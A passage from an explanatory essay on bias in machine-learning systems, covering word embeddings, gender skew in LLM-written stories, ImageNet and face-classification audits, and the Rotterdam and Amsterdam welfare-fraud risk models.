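If most astronomers who died in those years were men, the embedding may simply have learned a fact. Caliskan and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. They scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss a related argument, that embeddings merely reflect society and that people should therefore correct society rather than the embeddings.

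The association between names and pleasantness is harder to explain this way, because no statistic shows that people called Jamal are less pleasant than people called Brad. Unequal circumstances could still explain part of the score. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same research, includes "poverty", "jail" and "sickness" among its unpleasant words and "diploma" and "health" among its pleasant ones, and Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be poor or in prison. But when the team tested the names from the résumé experiment with a shorter list of words such as "joy", "friend", "nasty" and "awful", the effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28, which is still large. The remaining association looks much more like a product of how people write about one another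 than of their circumstances.

Even an accurate association can do harm when a program applies it to an individual. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses a word embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. Two pages differ only in the student's name, John or Mary. The embedding places "John" closer to computing words than "Mary", so the search engine ranks John's page higher. The embedding may accurately reflect the share of women among programmers, but that share doesn't help to choose between these two students, whose pages already show that both study computer science.

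A model's output can also be more skewed than reality. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures of people at work with labour statistics and found a higher proportion of men in the pictures. For professions with no strong gender stereotype, 68% of the people shown were men. The study covered only images, so it can't establish what happens in text, but it shows that the claim that a model reflects reality has to be checked against data.

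### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to repair the embedding itself. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and found the direction that these differences had most in common. They called it the gender direction, g. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its list that lay along g:

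new list = w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the lists and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers now judged 6% of the generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. "He is to doctor as she is to …" now produced "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remained after the repair. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender beforehand and had a program sort their repaired lists of numbers into two clusters, without telling it anything about gender. The clusters matched the old lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words correctly identified the old lean of 88.9% of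 4,000 others. An alternative method, which concentrates gender in one number during training so that users can discard that number, gave 85.6% on the clustering test and 96.5% on the classification test.

The repair left most of the pattern because it changed each word's distance from "he" and "she" but hardly changed the words' distances from one another. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting the group column from the invented admissions records failed for a similar reason, because the postcodes still indicated group. A classifier that learned to mark down résumés containing one stereotypically female word could also mark down those containing nearby words, without using the gender direction.

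Some of the gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg recovered may reflect topics rather than stereotypes. Their most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Words about clothing or sport would cluster by topic even in a society without sexism, so a gender-neutral embedding that still grouped related words might fail their test to some extent. But a later program could still use the clusters in the repaired embedding to discriminate, whatever their cause.

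*Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy by one of the researchers behind the association test, argues against altering embeddings at all. It claims that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning" and proposes a separate component to control how a system acts on what it has learned. The stable test scores after Bolukbasi and colleagues' repair seem to contradict the claim about meaning, but they are weak evidence because the repair removed so little. Brunet and colleagues' deletions are a better counterexample, because they removed most of one measured association and left performance on analogies intact. The case for controlling a system's actions doesn't depend on the claim about meaning, since an employer can forbid a program to use names in ranking applicants whether or not anyone can clean the embedding.

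### Animal stories written by recent models

The language models behind current chatbots represent each word with a list of numbers that depends on its context. Post-training also changes how the models respond, so a chatbot may decline to state a stereotype that still affects its answers. Researchers now mostly examine the text that models write. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared replies to female and male versions of the same requests. Meta's model Llama 3.3 used "home" 18 times in the female set and seven times in the male set, and used "empower" nine times in the female set and never in the male set. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that adding two stereotypically male traits to a story prompt shifted the characters' gender further towards male than adding one did.

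To find out whether a model exaggerates a human habit, researchers need people to do the same task, because comparing two prompts shows only that the model treats them differently. Nield's *'Virtually Absent'* (August 2026) reported on such a study. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a line in which a talking animal says "I must go to the river" or names another of four places. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt didn't indicate its sex. The team collected 23,800 stories and used the pronouns to classify each animal. They compared these with 1,327 stories by readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who had completed almost the same line about the river.

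| Stories | Female animal | Male animal | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| Models, all four places | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |

The paper reports that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this compares the models' stories about all four places with human stories about only one, the river. In the river stories alone, the models were just under five times less likely to do so. People made the animals in these stories male three times as often as female, while the models made them male 11 times as often as female. Nield reports that male animals appeared twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books.

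The comparison with the magazine's readers can't establish bias amplification in the strict sense, because that requires the training data as a baseline and the readers are not a sample of the people who wrote it. The pattern also varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while its older GPT-4o did so in 40% of stories. OLMo 3, an open model, gave no gender in 85% of stories. Mistral Medium produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all cats.

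Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to avoid bias contributed to this. If post-training rewards neutral wording, a model will write "it" or "the bear" wherever gender is uncertain. This explanation remains a hypothesis. Walsh, on a university news page quoted by Nield, describes the models as largely proprietary, so researchers can only "poke at them from the outside". The hypothesis also can't fully explain the result. If the models had replaced people's gendered pronouns with "it" at random, the remaining animals would still have been male about three times as often as female.

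Dogs are the clearest exception. In the river stories, the models left a dog's gender open less often than people did (36% of cases compared with 43%), so neutral wording had not replaced the female dogs. Yet only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs across all four places were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in the human stories. Even if all 19 had been in river stories, they would have made up only about 2% of the dogs there. Some other process must favour "he" when a model chooses a pronoun. It could be a tendency to pick the most common answer, as in the florist example, or an uneven effect of post-training. Running the same prompts on a base model and on the chatbot built from it would help distinguish these explanations, but Finkley and colleagues tested only finished models.

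## Photo collections drawn mostly from a few countries

A program that learns to recognise objects needs labelled photographs. In the 2010s researchers often got these from ImageNet, a free collection of 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Most of them used a subset of 1,000 categories, which was the basis of an annual contest. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that leading programs had an error rate of about 25% in 2011 and that a model called AlexNet reduced it to 16% the next year. Developers then used models trained on ImageNet as the starting point for other software, such as programs that caption pictures, so gaps in the collection could affect that software too.

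### Categories, searches and clicks

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the ImageNet team collected its images. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. A program then entered each category's name into image search engines, along with related terms and translations, and downloaded the results. At the time, search engines relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about a tenth of the pictures they returned matched the category.

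To remove pictures that didn't match their category, the team hired more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check some 160 million candidates. A worker saw one category, such as "Burmese cat", with a definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on those that showed it. A picture entered the collection if enough workers agreed.

Requiring workers to agree usually makes labels more reliable, but it can also select for stereotypes. ImageNet's "Bahamian" category consisted mostly of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines had returned the most visually distinctive pictures, and that workers could agree only on those. An ordinary photograph of someone from the Bahamas gives a stranger no way to confirm the label.

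### Bridegrooms labelled as armour

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and accompanying text to find the country of origin of some pictures in ImageNet and in Open Images, a newer collection of about 9 million.

| Share of located pictures | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
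| China | 1% | 1% |

The pictures with a known location (about 2 million in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet) may not be typical of the rest, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

To see what this did to a model, the researchers asked paid raters in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures for various labels, choosing people from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often classified the raters' bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour, and classified others as "academic gown" or "vestment". "Bridegroom" is one of the contest's 1,000 categories, so the model had learned the label, but from photographs of different weddings. In every case the researchers examined, the face was the part of the picture that had influenced the model most. They had expected it to be the clothes, since most of the wrong answers were types of clothing, and the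 paper does not explain the result.

The test probably understates the problem. The raters found their pictures through web search, and a second set, from 15 countries, had passed through an image classifier, so both sets probably lacked weddings that these tools failed to recognise. The list of categories was also partly American, and the raters struggled to find anyone from their communities who fitted "infielder", a baseball position, or "Captain America".

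### The same object in different homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday life at different income levels, taken by its own photographers rather than found through a search engine. They visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used the collection's pictures of 117 kinds of household item to test services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, plus one model trained on public data. Each system made five guesses per picture, and human annotators judged whether any was right.

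All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. When shown soap in a Nepalese home, all six guessed food, such as cheese or bread. For soap in a British home, their guesses included the sink, the toilet and, in one case, a soap dispenser. Most of these guesses also missed the soap, but they suggest that the systems had recognised a bathroom.

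Some of the gap may come from the test. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use. A "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps things cool, so a system that answers "pot" is arguably right. The annotators also all lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues think this made little difference.

The researchers suggest two causes. Popular collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly searched in English. When the researchers searched Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. Adding more Indian pictures through English searches would therefore bring in mainly those tagged in English. Income also seems to matter separately from geography, so a collection could have the right number of pictures from every country and still show mostly well-off homes.

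A follow-up, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), compared annotators' descriptions of the photographs. Roofs, ceilings, nappies and radios differed most between poor and rich homes. Floors differed in texture and pattern, radios in colour and shape, and kitchen sinks in shape, background and how the photograph presented them. Because the objects differed in so many ways, correcting for colour or background alone would not be enough.

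### Error rates by skin type and sex

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that classify a face as male or female. They first examined the test sets researchers were using to evaluate such programs. In IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program could misclassify all of those women and still reach 95.6% accuracy.

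Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the lower three grades lighter and the upper three darker. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

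| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column depends heavily on who is in the test. If Microsoft's program had made errors at these rates on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 2%.

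The gap also appeared among the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. Poorer photographs therefore don't seem to explain the gap, even though the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study could not link the errors to a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data. Skin tone alone doesn't account for the results, since Face++ did better on darker men than on lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

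Companies later collected more varied faces. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that IBM drew on Bollywood films, and that Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. According to the magazine, the models did better on darker faces with better data. This fits the explanation that the training data was skewed, though the companies could have changed other parts of their systems at the same time.

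### Insults among the categories

Only three of the contest's 1,000 categories describe people: bridegroom, scuba diver and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 such categories, which attracted little attention for a decade. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found a smiling woman in a bikini labelled a "slattern" and a "slut", and a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure" and a "loser". They trained a model on only the person categories and put it on a website, ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see how the model classified them.

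The low-paid online workers whose prejudices The Art Newspaper (2019) blamed were only partly responsible, because they did not choose the words. The words came from WordNet, which tries to cover the whole language, including insults. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed categories whose definitions contained words such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults are defined without such words. The main problem was that workers then had to decide which pictures showed a "loser", which no picture can show. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to accept a picture when it fits a stereotype.

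The team had begun reviewing the person categories in 2018. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of them as unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were sensitive, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The unsafe categories held 600,040 pictures, just over half of all those in the person categories. Many other categories were harmless but described something a picture can't show, such as "philanthropist". After asking workers how easily each word called up a mental image, the team recommended keeping only 158 categories. ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection and left the contest's 1,000 categories unchanged.

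The removal had little effect on the models people were using. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a public library and found that only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Another 24 had used the 2011 version, which still contained the insults and was no longer available on the official website. Luccioni and Crawford also object to the principle behind the removal, because even the cleaned версion sorts people into fixed types by appearance. Yang and colleagues partly agree, warning that a "safe" label isn't necessarily one that a program can or should infer from a photograph.

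### More women cooking than in the photographs

A model can amplify a bias in its training data even when the labels are correct. *Men Also Like Shopping* demonstrated this with imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new cooking pictures.

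The model chose the activity and the person together, adding up a score for each combination. A spatula raised the score for cooking, and because most cooks in the training pictures were women, "cooking" combined with "woman" scored higher than "cooking" combined with "man". When the figure was hard to make out, that difference could decide whether the model predicted a woman or a man. The amplification averaged 5 points across all activities and 7 points for those where one sex had made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but only 12% in the model's predictions.

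The researchers changed how the model's answers were selected, without changing the trained model itself. A program labelled all the new pictures, counted the men and women for each activity, and compared their shares with those in the training data. Where the shares differed by more than 5 percentage points, it slightly lowered the score of the over-represented combination of gender and activity, then labelled the pictures again. It repeated this up to 100 times. The first answers to change were those where the scores for a man and a woman had been close.

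This cut the average amplification by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The cooking example improved less, with the share of women falling from 84% to 80%.

### Whether biased data is the whole explanation

In June 2020 a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE searches for a realistic face that matches the blurred original when shrunk, using a model trained on photographs from Flickr. Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said most of the training faces were white, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

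Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied to LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient collected the exchange, much of which turned to how people were arguing. Critics thought LeCun was lecturing an expert on her own subject, while his defenders thought he was arguing in good faith and that others had misrepresented him.

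LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias, and listed others, including a system's objective and how people use it. He argued that engineers used to design by hand the features a program looked for, which introduced their assumptions. Modern networks learn features from raw pixels, he said, and the choice of network type doesn't intrinsically favour any kind of person. He concluded that data was the main source of bias, and thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. Someone pointed out in reply that this is also a choice about the algorithm.

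The evidence on PULSE partly supports him. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE's makers also blamed unbalanced data, and that when they trained it on more varied faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so the single sharp face the designers chose to show users is still a guess, and more varied training faces would change which guess appears.

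Gebru's objection was about harm, a wider question than what went wrong in one program. *Gender Shades* cites an investigation which found that US police were more likely to run face-recognition searches on African Americans than on other people. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, a group whose members the police searched for twice as often would suffer about twice as many false matches per person, and changing the training photographs would not remove that difference.

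Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the technical case that design matters. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. The researchers then used the same pictures to train smaller versions, removing up to 99% of the weights along the way, as developers do to fit a model onto a phone. Removing 95% lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the extra errors did not fall evenly:

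| Error rate | Full model | 95% of weights removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 5.2% | 6.2% | 21% |
| Older people | 5.7% | 7.8% | 36% |
| Women | 7.2% | 8.9% | 25% |
| Men | 2.4% | 3.0% | 24% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |

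In the experiment by Hooker and colleagues, total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women. They emphasise the 50% rise in men wrongly labelled blond, but the model also began to miss many more blond women, so the result for the two sexes is more mixed than that figure suggests. The result is clearer for older people, who are rarer in the collection. The experiment shows that a design decision can redistribute errors while the training pictures stay the same.

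In a later article, which FinRegLab summarises in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker adds that training length and some privacy techniques can also affect accuracy for under-represented groups. She doubts that developers can rely on repairing data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would need advance knowledge of which characteristics matter and complete, reliable labels for them, and that they rarely have either.

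This is all consistent with the claim that data is the main source of bias, since some of the damage from compression fell on groups that were already rare in the data. The practical disagreement is over who has to act. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing takes responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm. Developers who know that their data is skewed and that compression will make the errors worse for some people can measure the effect before they release the smaller model.

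### Photographs taken with consent

The commercial systems in these studies date from 2017 and 2019, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The gap has narrowed for faces, at least where companies trained on more varied pictures. In 2023, researchers were still investigating why systems recognized household objects less accurately in photos from poorer homes. Measuring the remaining gaps requires varied test photographs, which have been scarce.

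In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with more than 10,000 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. The participants were paid volunteers, and Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* notes that they received detailed information about the project and its risks before they agreed. ImageNet's makers had taken people's pictures from the web without asking. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which describes FHIBE, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) argue that such scraping makes biased data worse and raises legal problems. Sony found no existing dataset that fully met its standards, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*.

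FHIBE is for testing models and is far too small to replace ImageNet as training data. Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2025) says that even a dataset of this size was difficult and expensive to make. FHIBE averages about 25 people per country or region, so it can be used to compare broad groups much more reliably than individual countries. Because its pictures are of people, it can't be used to test whether a program still mistakes a Nepalese family's soap for food.

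## Caseworkers' records in Dutch welfare-fraud models

A city learns whether someone's benefit is correct only by investigating that person, so gaps in welfare records are harder to fill than gaps in a photo collection, where researchers can send photographers to more homes. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained models on the results of past investigations, so the models depended on officials' earlier decisions about whom to investigate.

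Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to help choose which of them to check. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years requesting the model, its code and its training data. The city withheld the training data but sent charts of each column, and the file behind the charts turned out to contain the records themselves, without names or the results of the investigations. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the tests they then ran on the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021.

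### From a caseworker's file to a risk score

The model had 315 inputs. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which republishes WIRED's article, 54 of them came from caseworkers' subjective assessments of traits such as a person's ability to convince and influence others. Other inputs included the length of the person's last relationship and the number of emails they had sent to the city. The inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language. One column gave each person's language as a number, and about half the people had a 0, which the city could not explain.

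Caseworkers could also write comments, but the software recorded only whether a comment existed, as a 1 or a 0. The comment "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that a risk model would use their notes.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Each person was labelled with the result of the investigation, fraud or no fraud, although "fraud" included honest mistakes on forms. The training program used these cases to build 500 decision trees, one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree has up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers determine a number. To score somebody, the model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

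The city ranked all recipients by score and typically called in the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. The city's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) states that an official always carried out the check and did not know how the person had been selected. Some people only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

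### How tips can make a group look dishonest

When Rotterdam checked recipients at random, it found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. In the training data the figure was about 50%, because the city had found many of those cases in other ways. Braun and colleagues say these included anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city told them that it also added people selected by the risk model to the data, and it retrained the model every year.

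This is the selective-labels problem, and an invented example shows how it can affect migrants. Suppose 20% of recipients who have passed the Dutch language requirement have an irregularity, and so do 20% of those who haven't. The city investigates 1,000 people from each group. Neighbours report people who haven't passed more often, and 60% of tips about either group are right.

| | Irregularities in random checks | Irregularities after tips | Share in the training data |
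|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 180 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 24% |
| Not passed | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 40% |

A model trained on these 2,000 cases will give higher scores to people who haven't passed, even though the two groups are equally honest. Every label is correct, but the table doesn't record which cases began with a tip, so training links the higher rate of fraud found in those cases to the language column.

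If officials run a theme investigation and check every young man in a district, they find the true rate of fraud in that group. But the group would then look more honest than one whose members the city had investigated only after tips.

Braun and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which a biased model sends investigators back to the same groups. In the invented example, though, the loop would weaken the bias. If the model picked another 1,000 people from the second group because of the language column alone, 200 would have irregularities, and the group's recorded rate would fall from 40% to 30%. The model would still send far more investigators to that group, and most irregularities among people with low scores would go unrecorded.

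Nobody outside the city knows which groups the tips concerned, so the example shows only what could have happened in Rotterdam. The label could also lead to the same result. People who read Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on Dutch forms, and a model trained to count mistakes as fraud would learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

### Yusef's place on the list

To show how the inputs combined, the journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare who was born in Rotterdam, and changed his record until it matched that of "Yusef", an invented migrant from Iraq. Yusef had been a teacher there, and his caseworker doubted that the Netherlands would recognise his degree. The journalists ranked 30,000 people from lowest to highest risk, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was likely to face an investigation.

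| Change to the record | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 16,815 |
| Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Lives with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find a job in Rotterdam | 3,290 | 28,746 |

Together, these inputs indicate Yusef's origin even though none of them records it, as the postcodes did in the invented admissions example. The caseworker's opinion is partly another measure of his Dutch, because caseworkers often judged people who had not met the language requirement unlikely to find work soon. People with weak Dutch were also less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and for a profile like Yusef's, a missing comment raised the score slightly.

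The positions are approximate because the city did not release its real list, so the journalists simulated one from the average and spread of the scores. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, because the trees combine inputs. Yusef is also an unfavourable case. When Braun and colleagues gave everyone in the training data a similar migrant profile and changed nothing else in their records, a little over 16% were above the high-risk line, compared with 10% before.

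### Who scored high

In the real records, the journalists found that people who had not passed the language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the top tenth of risk scores as those who had. Other differences between the groups could explain this gap, so the journalists also made copies of the whole dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone, and scored each copy. Not passing the language requirement still made a high-risk score more than 1.5 times as likely. When they changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, weak speakers were 2.2 times as likely as strong speakers to be flagged.

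In the real records, parents were about twice as likely as non-parents to be flagged. Most of this difference came from other characteristics, since changing the data so that everyone had one child had only a small effect. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. A dataset in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man. Not every migrant group had a higher share of high scores, since Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented among the high scorers.

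Age mattered more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The Pulitzer Center says the model's conclusion about young people came from a sample too small to be useful. That criticism is fair for people under 27, but scores also fell steadily through the older age groups, so the general trend can't depend on those 52 people.

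These comparisons show whom the model flagged, but not whether the flags were wrong. If one group had more irregularities, an accurate model would flag its members more often. Testing whether the flags were correct would require the outcomes of investigations, ideally random ones, and the city refused to release those outcomes.

### Rotterdam's defence and its planned replacement

Rotterdam accepted the findings, said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, and conceded that the model could never be entirely free of bias. The city had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. That year its audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and that the safeguards were too weak. Some later accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, say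 the 2023 investigation ended the model's use. That paper mainly argues that the city could have found such biases before launch by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare.

The city did dispute one point. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a councillor, it insisted that the model had selected people for periodic reviews, not fraud investigations. It said that fraud investigations begin with a specific report or sign of fraud and had never used an algorithm. It added that most irregularities found in the reviews were errors, and that correcting them early helped the recipient. This makes the use of the model seem less accusatory, but it also confirms that the label was a poor measure of fraud.

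The city also maintained that the model worked. According to its privacy assessment, reviews of people the model selected between 2018 and 2021 led to more terminated benefits and repayments than random or theme-based reviews did. An internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist consulted by the journalists, looked at the model's error curve and called it "essentially random guessing". The two judgements differ less than they seem to. If the 50% improvement applied to recipients in general, about 32 of every 100 people selected would have had an irregularity, compared with 21 under random selection, and the other 68 would have been reviewed despite having none.

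Gemeente Rotterdam planned to train the replacement model only on people it had selected at random. This would solve the problem in the invented example, because random checks found irregularities in 20% of both groups. The city also planned to drop any input whose correlation with a protected characteristic was 0.3 or more. One employee would check for links with origin using the population register, which would never be given to the model.

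But this test checks only one input at a time. Eight inputs unrelated to one another, each with a correlation of 0.25 with origin, would all pass but have a combined correlation of about 0.7. The planned final check was better suited to catching this because it compared the people selected with all recipients. If 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those selected had to be women.

The assessment also claimed that the new model would by definition beat random selection because it would be trained on random checks. That doesn't follow, since a model whose inputs don't predict irregularities would do no better than chance. The city never tested the claim in use, because it had paused development by September 2023.

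### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center, is MIT Technology Review's account of the project, reported with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

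Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said the aim was to check only people who needed checking. More than half of investigations into applications found nothing wrong, and Bodaar said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases. The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which might have indicated ethnicity. Its predictions were also easier to trace than those of Rotterdam's 500-tree model. But it too was trained on records of past investigations, about 3,400 of them, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

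### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model. A flag counted as wrong if the application did not merit an investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
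| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it considered needless investigations the main harm and thought each group should face them at the same rate.

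Even a model that met this goal could treat blameless applicants unequally. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants merited no investigation, but only 40% of the non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, those errors would affect 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 34% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants.

A better model can reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing it on one measure will always increase it on another. But when the groups differ in the share of people who merit investigation, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four rows.

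Every row except the first also depends on investigators' judgements, so those rows might not reveal prejudice in the judgements. Similarly, testing the hospital's risk score against spending did not reveal its bias.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

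To correct the model's bias on nationality, the data scientists gave some training cases more influence than others. Reweighting multiplies each case's error by a weight before the training program averages the errors:

weighted error = (1/n) × [w₁ × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The table uses invented numbers and a standard way of setting the weights. They change in the same direction as Amsterdam's did.

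| | Cases | Weight | Cases × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
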